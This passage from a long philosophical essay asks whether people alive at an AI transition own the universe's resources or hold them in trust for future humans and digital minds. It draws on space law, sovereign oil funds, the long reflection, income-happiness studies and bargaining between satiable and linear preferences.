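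Weiss's theory gives rights to generations as groups, whoever their members turn out to be, to avoid the non-identity problem. People in the year 3000 could complain that their generation had received too little, even though a fairer policy would have produced different people. But after the transition there may be no clear sequence of generations. If the trustees never die, they never have to hand anything over, and most of the beneficiaries will live alongside them.

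### What space law provides

Existing law stops countries from owning galaxies, but it does not appoint anyone to look after them. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes space free for every state to explore and use. Article II bars any state from acquiring any part of it, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means.

Martinez and Johnson (2026) argue in *Is space a Global Common?* that space belongs to no one, rather than to everyone, as some people infer. The treaty's drafters used the phrase "province of all mankind" for the exploration and use of space, not for the places themselves.

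The 1979 Moon Agreement is much closer to a trust. Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". The parties also agree to set up an international system to govern mining when it is about to become feasible, but they have not done so. Only 17 states are still parties after Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024, and the United States, Russia and China never ratified the agreement. It also covers only the solar system, so it would not protect resources in other galaxies even if every state joined.

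Martinez and Johnson trace a long decline in support for the idea of space as a commons. A United Nations commission on the environment called space a commons in 1987. An American presidential order rejected that view in 2020, and the UN's 56-page *Pact for the Future* (2024) contains neither "commons" nor "common heritage". They also cite a study of space agreements which found that richer countries refer to such principles less. This is good evidence that the governments best able to reach space don't want to share control of it, but it does not show that they would be entitled to keep what they find there.

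Martinez and Johnson also object on moral grounds that it would be the height of hubris for humans to declare other planets the property of humankind. This seems right, but it applies at least as strongly to a plan to divide the galaxies among 8.2 billion humans. A trust could avoid the problem by including digital minds, and perhaps life that began elsewhere, among its beneficiaries.

National mining laws treat space more like a fishery, where a crew owns its catch but not the sea. A 2015 American law gives citizens and companies the right to own, use and sell whatever they extract from the Moon, asteroids and other celestial bodies. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have laws with a similar purpose. The Artemis Accords, non-binding agreements that the United States has led since 2020, also accept extraction. More than 40 countries have signed them. The accords endorse every UN space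 treaty except the Moon Agreement.

The comparison with fishing works for a company that takes a few tonnes of ice from the Moon, but not for one that can take apart a whole star, because fishing leaves the sea in place and the star would be gone. Such a company could obey the ban on owning stars and still own every atom it removed from them.

A UN working group is slowly discussing the law on space resources, according to 80,000 Hours. Agreement on distant galaxies might be easier to reach than agreement on asteroids, since no government expects to profit from them soon. Forethought describes a suggestion by Ord that any new space law could make claims outside the solar system depend on international agreement. Forethought fears that without a rule like this, the policy will be "seizers keepers", under which whoever takes the resources first holds them indefinitely.

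### Two funds that share oil money

Norway and Alaska have each had to decide how much of an oil windfall the people alive at the time may spend. Norway's parliament created a fund for the state's oil revenue in 1990. The fund invests the money abroad and held about 19.7 trillion kroner ($1.7 trillion) at the end of 2024. Under a guideline from 2001, the government should spend only what the fund is expected to earn after inflation. The government first estimated this return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. Three percent of the fund is about 590 billion kroner, or a little over 100,000 kroner ($9,000) for each of 5.6 million Norwegians. If the forecast is right, the fund keeps its value and can pay out as much a century from now as it does today.

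Norway can do this because it sold its oil and bought assets that grow. Galaxies can't be exchanged for such assets because there is no buyer outside the universe, and they don't grow if left unused. If trustees used 3% of what remained each year, half the endowment would be gone in 23 years. After a thousand years, only 120 million stars would remain from the original 20 billion galaxies.

Starlight is the closest thing to interest on cosmic resources, since it disappears into space if nobody collects it. Using it is a nearly perfect usufruct, because it takes nothing that later people could have had. Without using any other star, everyone now alive could have an equal share of the Sun's output, which would give each person more than 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses today.

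A cosmic version of Norway's rule could also let trustees use a little of the stock itself. If they wanted the endowment to last 100 trillion years, roughly as long as the longest-lived stars will burn, they could use up 20 million stars a year. At today's population, each person would get one star about every 400 years. That is very generous, but it treats years equally rather than people, so each person's share would shrink as the population grew.

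Alaska pays people directly. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund, whose capital the state can invest but not spend. The fund is now worth around $80 billion. Since 2018 state law has limited the yearly draw to about 5% of the fund's average recent value, which is roughly $4 billion, or $5,400 for each of 740,000 Alaskans. Most of the draw pays for state government. The rest is divided equally among people of all ages who meet the residence rules, and each received $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

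Alaska originally planned to pay adults $50 for every year they had lived in the state since it joined the Union in 1959. Payments would have ranged from $50 for someone who had arrived a year before to $1,050 for someone who had been there throughout. The US Supreme Court struck this down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), holding that a state could not divide benefits among its citizens according to their past contributions. Alaska paid everyone $1,000 instead. The ruling applies American constitutional law, so it does not bind anyone dividing cosmic resources. But the rejected plan closely resembles priority for the living, and the equal dividend is a tested alternative.

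A cosmic dividend would go each year to everyone who existed that year. Living people would be the first to receive it, and for a while the only ones, but they would have no right to a larger share than a digital mind created later. If the trust distributed only the Sun's power, and the population grew a thousandfold, each person would still get more than twice the power all of humanity uses today. If the population kept growing, the trust would eventually need to collect light from other stars or limit how quickly people created more claimants.

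### The long reflection

Trustees also have to decide what the property is for. Ord and MacAskill propose that humanity put off that decision. *What is existential security?*, an online post that quotes extensively from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, describes the three phases of his strategy. Humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe, then spends a long time working out what would be best, and only then tries to achieve its potential. Ord calls the second phase the long reflection. During it, people would settle little or nothing outside the solar system.

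*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces interviews in which MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million. He compares this to a young person who spends a few minutes thinking before choosing a career. His main reason for wanting such a long debate is that people have often been confident and wrong. Aristotle, for example, thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. MacAskill would let AI systems supply arguments, but he calls it reckless to simply tell them to work out what is right and do it. He also considers dividing the universe equally among the living and letting them trade. He expects this to turn out fairly well but worries that many owners would miss the correct moral view, if there is one.

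The reflection might be much shorter than 10,000 years. *For A Deep Reflection*, an online essay, argues that AI systems could do more thinking in a few years than humans could in a thousand. It warns that if people had settled the galaxy a few centuries ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that people today might take factory farming. Forethought now treats the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", its name for a society that hasn't chosen a particular future in advance but is well placed to reach a very good one.

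Waiting wastes very little, because few galaxies move out of reach each year. A delay of 10,000 years would reduce the endowment by about three millionths, including the fuel that stars would burn in the meantime.

The risk of extinction matters far more. If humanity stayed in one solar system and had a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year, its chance of extinction over 10,000 years would be about 1%. That is more than 3,000 times the loss from leaving stars and galaxies unused. This is why Ord puts safety first, and it is a good reason to allow a few distant settlements early on as insurance.

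A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* raises the same danger and adds that people who reason for a long time without testing their ideas tend to accumulate mistakes. The commenter would rather reflect and expand at the same time. Trustees could address much of this concern by allowing some experiments. A hundred star systems with different ways of life would teach people a great deal and would use up less than one part in a billion of the Milky Way. But the settlers would have to be unable to launch their own probes, or the experiment might decide how the universe is used for everyone.

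Economist Robin Hanson (2021) rejects the long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* thinks the disagreement is about values, because Hanson does not especially want the distant future to be good by the standards of people today. People who do want that still have reason to worry about how anyone would enforce a long reflection. A single group could end it by launching self-replicating probes. To prevent that for 10,000 years, some authority would have to watch every launch site, and it might use its power for other things.

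Lukas Gloor doubts that leaving decisions to wiser successors does much to prevent the worst futures. He argues that if careful and compassionate people end up in charge, most of the danger has already passed. The worst outcomes are more likely to come from events that nobody controls, and a plan for reflection helps only if people can carry it out.

### Who would hold the trustees to account

Unlike Ruth's grandchildren, who can sue the solicitor, people who do not exist yet can't sue anyone. Jefferson thought that between one generation and another there was "no umpire but the law of nature". Under Weiss's theory, a guardian or ombudsman would bring cases on behalf of future generations as a group.

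Several countries have tried something similar. In a later article, *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* (2024), Weiss reports that Wales has a commissioner for future generations and Finland has a parliamentary committee. Hungary has an ombudsman, but Israel no longer does, and a French council lasted only briefly. The constitutions of at least 81 states mention future generations. Courts can also enforce such duties. In 2014 India's Supreme Court allowed iron mining in Goa only if there was a trust fund for future generations, and ordered experts to propose an annual limit on ore extraction.

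These examples show that trustees will sometimes accept limits but can also remove them. Living people created the office in Israel and later closed it. In Goa, a court with power over the mining companies could enforce its ruling. No court has power over all of humanity, and the judges of any such court would be living people with a share in the outcome.

The living would be strongly tempted to interpret their duties in their own favour. *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity* warns that they will do so if future people have no rights to match those duties. They might, for example, pay themselves a fee, as professional trustees do. A fee of 1% of 20 billion galaxies would give each living person 2.4 billion stars. Alaska's dividend has suffered from this kind of pressure. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the payments, and in 2016 the governor cut the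 dividend roughly in half to help with a budget deficit.

One answer is to build enforcement into the probes, as in Forethought's proposal to put an AI nightwatchman on each one. These AI systems could refuse to dismantle a star without the trust's permission. This would protect the beneficiaries much better than an ombudsman could, but only if the people who wrote their instructions were loyal trustees.

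The trust should also become easier to enforce once its beneficiaries arrive. People harmed by today's nuclear waste in 10,000 years will never meet those who buried it, but digital minds may exist within years of the transition and could demand an accounting from trustees who are still alive. They would be most at risk before they had any power. Each new group would then have an interest in keeping out the next, so enforcement would still need to protect those who had not yet arrived.

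### Whose purposes a trust would serve

Even honest trustees might do harm if the terms of the trust were wrong. Jefferson thought each generation should be free to find other uses for land that earlier generations had given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges. A rich man in 1500 could pay for priests to pray for his soul for ever, but his descendants might have preferred to spend the money on a school. English law eventually allowed courts to redirect a charitable gift whose original purpose had become impossible or useless.

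A cosmic trust could limit the problem by having very few purposes. Weiss's principles require each generation to preserve resources but do not tell later people how to use them, or require anyone to predict what they will want. Madison's worry about frequent revision is a reason not to make the terms too easy to change, since people who expect the rules to lapse may fight over what replaces them. (Commitments that expire on a fixed date are one attempt to balance these risks.)

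But a trust has to choose its beneficiaries. If its founders decided in 2040 that digital minds were not persons, they could exclude almost everyone who will ever live, and the trustees would then be obliged to turn those minds away. In Jefferson's time, the people who supported a bad endowment eventually died. After the transition, the founders might live for a million years and keep insisting on their terms, so newcomers would need some power to change the terms without the founders' consent.

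## A generous share for everyone alive at little cost to the rest

People who think the living own the universe and people who think the living only hold it in trust may be able to settle their dispute with little sacrifice. Most of what people want for themselves, such as health, comfort, company and interesting things to do, would take a very small part of one galaxy. If living people kept enough for those wants and left the rest, they might give up almost nothing they care about.

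### Satiable and linear preferences

How well this works depends on how much good extra resources do for someone who already has a lot. A preference is satiable if a limited amount of resources satisfies it almost completely. For a woman who wants a house by a lake, a second house adds less than the first, and a thousandth adds almost nothing. A preference is linear if twice the resources is always about twice as good. A man who wants there to be as many happy people as possible has a linear preference, because the billionth star can support as many people as the first.

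On a graph of value against resources, a linear preference is a straight line, while a satiable preference is a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. On one such curve, *x* units of resources take a person *x*/(*x* + *h*) of the way to a ceiling, where *h* is the amount that takes them halfway. Someone who is half satisfied by one star is 91% satisfied by ten and 99.9% satisfied by a thousand. Economists more often use a logarithmic curve, on which every doubling of resources adds the same value. This curve has no ceiling, so no amount fully satisfies anyone. But going from one billion stars to two billion adds only as much value as going from one to two, so an extra star is worth almost nothing to someone who already has a billion.

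Many people have both kinds of preference. In the *Better Futures* series from Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse represent such a person with the formula

*U*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *y*,

where *x* is what she spends on herself, *y* is what she gives to good causes, and *f* is a curve that flattens. Suppose *f*(*x*) is 100 times the natural logarithm of *x*. An extra unit spent on herself is then worth 100/*x*, and an extra unit given away is always worth 1, so she spends on herself until she reaches 100 units and gives away everything beyond that. With 50 units she gives nothing. With 1,000 she keeps 10%, and with a million she keeps 0.01%.

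MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that great wealth would make most people so generous, because a selfish preference can be linear too. A man might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, collect galaxies as other people collect stamps, or want ever more shrines to himself. They estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. (Billionaires reinvest most of their income, so gifts may be 20% to 50% of what they actually spend.)

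### Generosity when it costs almost nothing

Bostrom and colleagues argue that even very weak generosity could be enough to provide for everyone. They imagine a world economy so large that 5% of it would give everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year, along with futuristic health care. For the 7.6 billion people alive when they wrote, this would take an economy of about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times the size of the 2017 economy, or roughly six doublings. Six doublings would take 210 years at the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled about every 35 years. But Hanson expects an economy run by human-level machine intelligence to double every year or even every month.

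As wealth grows, the difference between giving a little and giving nothing becomes more important than the difference between giving a little and giving a lot. When a poor state gives away 0.1% of its income, the sum is too small to matter much. A sufficiently rich state could end world poverty with 0.1% of its income, and giving 10% might add little. Similarly, a planner who cares mainly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals allows factory farming while her country is poor but bans it once the country is rich enough, however slight her concern for animals.

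Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter used in mathematics for a tiny positive quantity. They recommend it for satiable values that have some support and that nobody opposes except because of the resources required. They offer three reasons. Many people alive today would prefer a future in which such values are met. Powerful people who are unsure which values are correct could cover many possibilities with a trivial amount of resources. And anyone who feels some obligation to be charitable, or at least "to not be a complete jerk", has a reason to make sure these values are met.

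Living people's wish for long, comfortable lives fits this description well, since hardly anyone objects to it except over the resources it might use. A wish to rule over other people does not fit, however few resources it needs. But the argument extends beyond the living. It would equally support a small share for wild animals, old forests or religious communities, and the same comfortable minimum for someone born in 3000 if there were enough for everyone.

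### Minds that do more with less

There may not be enough for everyone, because digital minds could be extremely numerous and could benefit greatly from whatever they received. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe several ways to make one. For example, a digital mind may come to need much less energy than a human body. If the energy that supports a person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. A mind on fast hardware might also live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

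Digital minds might also enjoy themselves more. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave humans stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end a person's chances of having children, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers would not have to copy that imbalance. They could even build minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire for the universe to contain at least fourteen stars.

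Total utilitarians would give such minds everything, but ordinary ideas of fairness could also leave humans with very little. If a government paid an equal basic income to humans and to digital minds that copied themselves rapidly, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead spent the money wherever it bought the most life, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind before funding even a day for a human.

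An online post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the claims of individuals with those of populations. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first route they list is rapid reproduction, which makes a population large without making any member unusual. The distinction matters when resources are scarce. One vast mind that would gain more from a star than a billion humans would have a strong claim by itself, but a trillion modest minds would have an equally strong claim only if it is right to add up small benefits to different individuals, which many non-utilitarians deny.

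### Giving away 99.99% of the universe

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that C is about 99.99% as good as B for a total utilitarian, and may be more than 90% as desirable as A from an ordinary human perspective.

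The first figure is simple arithmetic, because a total utilitarian values resources in proportion to their amount. Shulman and Bostrom give no calculation for the second, but we can check it roughly. On Ord's count of 20 billion galaxies, 0.01% is 2 million galaxies, or about 24 million stars for each of 8.2 billion people. Humanity now uses about 2,300 watts per person, and a star like the Sun gives out nearly 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Going from today's level to 24 million stars would therefore take about 102 doublings, and reaching the 240 billion that each person would have under A would take about 115. On a logarithmic curve that starts from today's level, C is 88% as good as A, so their figure is a little high for that curve but very nearly right.

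The same method gives the value of other shares:

| Share for living people | Stars per living person | Value to a living person on a logarithmic curve | Value of the remainder on a linear view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way only | 12 | 70% | Over 99.99999% |
| 0.01% | 24 million | 88% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 2.4 billion | 94% | 99% |
| 50% | 120 billion | 99% | 50% |
| Everything | 240 billion | 100% | 0% |

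There is nothing special about 0.01%. A 1% share would be slightly better for the living, and the other side would still lose only 1%. An equal split would be a poor compromise, because raising the living people's share from 1% to 50% would gain them five percentage points, while the loss on the linear view would be 49 points.

How C compares with A depends heavily on how much a person values additional resources. If their satisfaction has a ceiling and one star gets them halfway there, C is practically as good as A. But if they need a whole galaxy to get halfway, C's 24 million stars are almost worthless compared with A's 2.4 galaxies. If value instead rises with the square root of resources, C is only 1% as good as A, and if value rises linearly, it is 0.01% as good.

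The loss under C is also small only as a proportion. It amounts to two million galaxies, as many as humanity would lose by waiting almost 700,000 years to set out. On Bostrom's estimate of 10 billion people per star, they could support 2 × 10²⁷ biological humans at once, and far more digital minds. A total utilitarian who could get B for certain would have no reason to give up those galaxies.

### A little for certain, or as much as possible

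Nobody can be certain of getting A or B, so both sides have a reason to compromise. Suppose one group of living people wants comfortable lives for everyone now alive and has logarithmic preferences. Another group of living people wants as many flourishing digital minds as possible and has linear preferences. If they fight, the winner takes everything and the loser keeps only what it has today.

The first group should prefer policy C to a fight unless its chance of winning is above 88%. The second should prefer C unless its own chance is above 99.99%. So both groups gain from C if the first group's chance of winning is between 0.01% and 88%. Above 88%, the first group can ask for more, but not much more. Even with a 95% chance of winning the whole universe, it would do about as well by taking 2% for certain. The second group would then get 98% of the universe instead of a 5% chance of all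 of it.

Under mutual-advantage contractarianism, future people get nothing because they have nothing to offer. In the bargain described here, living people with linear moral views bargain on their behalf, using whatever power those living people have. If hardly anyone alive holds such views, future people will get much less.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar exchange between a majority whose moral views are close to common sense and a smaller group of total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, the utilitarians take all the other galaxies, and each side gets nearly everything it wants. Groups could also trade if one cares specially about the Solar System and the other doesn't mind where its resources are, or if one wants benefits soon and the other is willing to wait a billion years. If one group wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, they could even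 use the same resources to create people who are both happy and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect superintelligent AI to make contracts much easier to negotiate and enforce.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people who want both personal comfort and resources for their favourite causes may be easier to satisfy now than after they become very rich. A woman who can't yet pay for her own medical care might gladly exchange any claim to distant galaxies for a guarantee of health and comfort. Once she is rich enough to have both, she wants further resources only for those causes, and a small share will no longer satisfy her.

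Someone who is unsure which moral view is correct has a reason to accept C even if nobody opposes her. Shulman and Bostrom think some ways of handling moral uncertainty would have her spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if she doubted that this was best, because so much would be at stake if it were. They find it more plausible that she should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if she thinks super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of them.

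### When compromise fails

Threats could destroy most of the benefits of trade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved.

Even a few threats could be disastrous if carried out. Suppose people use 99% of all resources to make the world good and 1% to make it as bad as possible by somebody else's standards. If a unit of bad offsets a unit of good, the future loses only 2% of its value. If bad things count a hundred times as much as good ones, the future is worse than an empty universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that any legal system could reliably prevent such threats while remaining stable and acceptable to everyone.

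If each living person got 24 million stars with no conditions attached, one of them could fill their stars with suffering minds, or threaten to. Forethought's proposal for an AI nightwatchman on every probe would help, because people could then own stars without being free to use them for torture. Shulman and Bostrom also want any compromise to restrict the production of extreme misery, even if humans lose something as a result, because humans can thrive without it.

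Trade also does little for people who all want as much as possible of the same thing. Annie and Bob both think the universe should be devoted to worship, but of different gods, so no act of worship will satisfy them both. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who mainly wants to protect the environment, even though she seems to have less in common with them. Two utilitarians might have the same problem if they disagreed about which experiences are best. In either case, a small share for the living would still take little from everyone else, but setting it aside might not make the fight over the other 99.99% any less fierce.

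A third danger is that very few people end up with power. Someone who controls everything has no need to bargain, so the living would get their share only if that person were generous. Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways to secure minimal generosity. Many people with different values could each keep some influence over the future, or a single all-powerful actor could happen to be slightly generous. The first seems much safer. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that majority rule has risks too, since a majority might ban something that matters little to it but a lot to a minority.

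### What income studies can and can't show

The argument assumes that most living people have satiable wants. Economists have tried to measure how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, using evidence such as saving, risk-taking and survey answers. This rate is *η* in Ramsey's formula. A value of 1 gives the logarithmic curve, and any value above 1 gives a curve with a ceiling. Many estimates fall between 1 and 2.

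That range is narrow enough to be useful for setting taxes, but it leaves the value of galaxies very uncertain. If *η* is 2, someone with 100 times today's average income has 99% of the gain that any amount of money could bring, and a single star would be far more than they could want. If *η* is 1, they would still be missing 12% with 24 million stars. There is no known reason to think that one value of *η* applies at every level of wealth, from a farmer's wage to a galaxy.

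Studies of happiness provide more direct evidence. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' emotional well-being stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), Killingsworth asked 33,391 employed adults in the United States to report on their phones how they felt at that moment, and found that average happiness rose with the logarithm of income, with no such limit.

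To resolve the conflict, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalysed the phone data together. Among the least happy 15% to 20% of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off, perhaps because money does little for heartbreak, bereavement or depression. Happiness kept rising for everyone else, and rose faster above $100,000 among the happiest 30%. The earlier study had found a plateau because its yes-or-no questions could identify unhappy people but not distinguish degrees of happiness. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study without estimating it from the new data. This criticism casts doubt on the plateau among unhappy people, but not on the rise in average happiness.

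For the average person, happiness fits a logarithmic curve of income well, but the effect is small. Median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000, or about 1.2 points for each of roughly four doublings. Extending this trend to 24 million stars would add about 125 points to a 100-point scale, so the trend must flatten at some point, or else the scale stops measuring what matters.

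Killingsworth has since looked at much richer people. *Money and Happiness* (2024) compares 33,269 working Americans with two wealthy groups, of 49 and 2,129 people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, people with low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7 on average, while the wealthiest groups rated theirs close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was almost three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes. Xataka On, a technology site, notes that Killingsworth published the study himself, without peer review.

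These results count against the idea that people soon have enough, but they provide very little evidence about stars. They compare rich people with poor people, so they don't prove that money caused the difference. Someone with $100 billion is ten million times richer than someone with $10,000, but that gap covers only 23 of the 102 doublings in the relevant range. Today's billionaires also can't buy an extra thousand years of life, and people may never stop wanting more life.

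### Wanting more than the neighbours

Some wants can be satisfied only by having more than other people. If a man wants the largest art collection in the galaxy and his rival builds a bigger one, he will want a bigger one still. Shulman and Bostrom describe the pleasures of status and power over others as "structurally scarce", because only a few people can be near the top.

There is some evidence that rank matters to ordinary people. *Income and Well-Being* compared the effects of a person's own income with those of average income in their county. It found that people with higher incomes were happier and more satisfied with life, while people in richer counties reported fewer negative emotions but were no happier. One interpretation is that extra money relieves hardship for everyone, but increases happiness only for those who get ahead of their neighbours.

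If so, giving everyone alive 24 million stars might do less for their happiness than each of them expects. But that is little reason to give them 240 billion each, because multiplying everyone's share by 10,000 wouldn't change anyone's rank among the living. It would improve their rank only relative to future people, and only by making future people poorer. Wanting to have more than people born later is a weak reason to take resources they could have used.

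### Keeping the stars and having a say

A more serious worry is that a small share may not be safe. Under policy C, living people would have neighbours with 10,000 times their resources, who might also think faster and vastly outnumber them. Someone who owned 24 million stars could lose them all if those neighbours changed their minds. Shulman and Bostrom agree that it is harder to stop one side from trampling the other later than to describe a division that suits both.

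They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect the arrangement and pass this attitude on to their successors. They compare this to how societies protect the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family, even though all are expensive to support. The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, since people hunted white rhinos nearly to extinction before protecting them. Designing people to accept a smaller share is also uncomfortable. Parents teach their children to respect existing rules, but many would object to engineering a child's genes so that she could hardly question those rules.

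Living people may also want a say in what happens to the other 99.99%. Bostrom and colleagues think most people's desire for power is satiable too. They expect most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of none. If that is right, guaranteed rights might satisfy most people. But voting rights would not guarantee much influence if digital minds could vote and copy themselves freely. Shulman and Bostrom mention a rule that would require anyone who makes a copy to share their vote with it, so that copying would not create extra votes. Even then, living people could gradually lose influence as other people created new minds.

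These difficulties are a reason to settle rights and enforcement before anyone gives up control, and perhaps to ask for a larger share as insurance, but they don't justify keeping everything. Someone afraid of losing her house needs good locks and an honest police force. Owning the rest of the city would mostly give other people a reason to attack her.

### What people are owed

People don't lose part of what they are entitled to just because they could manage with less. If a company owes a woman £1 million, it can't settle the debt by paying her £100,000 and pointing out that she will be nearly as happy. Likewise, if living people owned the endowment, taking 99.99% of it would wrong them even if they hardly noticed the loss. They could choose to give it away, and the argument from satiable preferences is an excellent reason to do so, but no living person could give away another's share.

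The same point applies to future people. On MacAskill's figure of 10²⁴ future people, an equal share would be 0.002 stars each. A living person who received 24 million stars would have 12 billion times as much. Each future person would lose only 0.01% of their share, but an accountant who takes a penny from each of a million clients has still stolen £10,000. Compensation for the risk that AI developers impose could justify part of the transfer, but far less than one star per living person. The rest would have to be a gift from future people. They might well agree to it, as many taxpayers willingly support pensioners they have never met, but nobody can ask them before the living take the stars.

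## Whether living people could use the whole

Leaving 99.99% of the universe to others would be a real sacrifice if living people could put entire galaxies to good use. A gift of 24 million stars looks generous because it is hard to imagine one person using them up, but a living person could live far longer, enlarge or speed up her mind, or make copies of herself, all of which could use resources that would otherwise support future people.

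### Living longer

Medicine could extend her life only to about 1,400 years, the figure in Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence. He notes that uploading could make lives vastly longer, because someone who runs on a computer can keep backups. Suppose she keeps backups at several sites, each site has a one-in-1,000 chance of being destroyed each year, and she replaces any backup she loses. The chance of losing them all in the same year is one in a billion with three sites and one in 10⁴⁸ with sixteen. These figures assume that the sites fail independently, but a war or a software fault could destroy them all together.

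A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Suppose an upload needs the same. The Sun will give out about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over ten billion years, and most smaller stars will give out roughly as much, because they are dimmer but last much longer. The 240 billion stars in 2.4 galaxies would therefore supply about 3 × 10⁵⁵ joules. At 20 watts, that would last one upload 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ seconds, or about 5 × 10⁴⁶ years. So one person could in principle use any share of the universe, however large, by living long enough.

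A person who lived for a billion years would use almost none of the universe's resources. At about 20 watts, that life would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ joules, which the Sun gives out in less than two billionths of a second. All 8.2 billion living people could live that long on 14 seconds of the Sun's output, or on 26 minutes of it at today's average of 2,300 watts per person.

Her energy use rises only in proportion to the years she lives. The last stars will burn out in roughly 100 trillion years, and to need a galaxy, she would have to live on stored energy for more than 10³² times as long as that. The matter storing that energy might not survive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* warns that protons might decay. Physicists have never seen this, but their experiments show only that protons last longer than about 10³⁴ years. If most protons decayed after 10³⁶ years, she would have used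 about five stars' worth of energy by then and would lose the rest.

### Faster and larger minds

She could use her share sooner by thinking faster. Shulman and Bostrom think a millionfold speed-up may be possible, and cite Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take close to double the hardware, up to speeds well above human. Near the limits of the technology, each doubling would take more than double. A mind running a million times faster than a brain would therefore need at least 20 million watts, but it would experience a million years in each calendar year.

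Her lifespan should probably be counted in years of experience. The philosopher Cody Gilmore describes David Lewis's distinction between external time, which is time itself, and personal time, which is roughly what a time traveller's wristwatch measures. According to Gilmore, Roy Sorensen argues that personal time is what matters to how bad death is and how valuable immortality is. If so, running faster does give her a longer life. But each year of experience still takes no fewer resources, so her 2.4 galaxies give her at most 5 × 10⁴⁶ such years.

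Enlarging her mind could use far more power. A mind that took a star's entire output would use about 2 × 10²⁵ times as much as a brain. Bostrom's figures in *Astronomical Waste* imply a similar ratio for computing power, since hardware around one star might manage 10⁴² operations per second, compared with about 10¹⁷ for a brain.

However, a mind spread over many stars would think very slowly, because light takes years to travel between neighbouring stars, compared with nearly 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit. A woman whose mind stayed around one star could still use 2.4 galaxies if she dismantled the other stars and shipped their fuel to her own. Using all of it would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ years, well within the minimum lifetime of protons.

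It is unclear how much a larger mind would benefit her. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if a mind's well-being grows more slowly than the resources it needs, the most efficient choice is to build vast numbers of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were best. Human brains also devote a lot of tissue to tasks such as detailed vision, although blind people are just as aware as anyone else. An enlarged human might therefore get less well-being from a star than a mind designed for the purpose.

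### Making copies

A person could copy herself with only a file that records her mind and the hardware to run it. Each copy uses as much power as the original and can make more copies, so their demand for power can grow exponentially. If their number doubled every year, they would need the Sun's entire output after 84 years. After 122 years they would need all the light of 2.4 galaxies, though reaching it would take them millions of years.

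Distance gives people a reason to copy themselves, since nobody can live in two galaxies at once. Forethought imagines a trade between Earl, who lives on Earth, and Andy, who lives in Andromeda. Andy runs copies of Earl, and in return Earl runs "hedonium", which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Earl would find it hard to check that Andy was running the copies, because from a distance a computer running them might look much the same as one running hedonium. Any evidence that Andy had cheated would also take two million years to reach Earl.

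| What she does | Power she uses | Energy she uses before the last stars burn out |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at normal speed | 20 watts | 0.0002 seconds of the Sun's output |
| Runs a million times faster | 20 million watts | Just under 3 minutes of the Sun's output |
| Enlarges her mind to use all of one star's output | 4 × 10²⁶ watts | The lifetime output of 10,000 stars |
| Makes enough copies to use all the light of 2.4 galaxies | 9 × 10³⁷ watts | The lifetime output of 240 billion stars |

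A living person would have to copy herself to use her whole share while the stars were still shining. Whether the copies' lives would benefit her is a separate question.

### What existing people stand to gain

In 2003, Bostrom considered how much people alive today could gain from space settlement. If none of them will live to use cosmic resources, each would lose about 40 years of life in an extinction. He calls this a large disaster, but roughly on the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, so someone who cares only about existing people would have no overriding reason to concentrate on preventing extinction.

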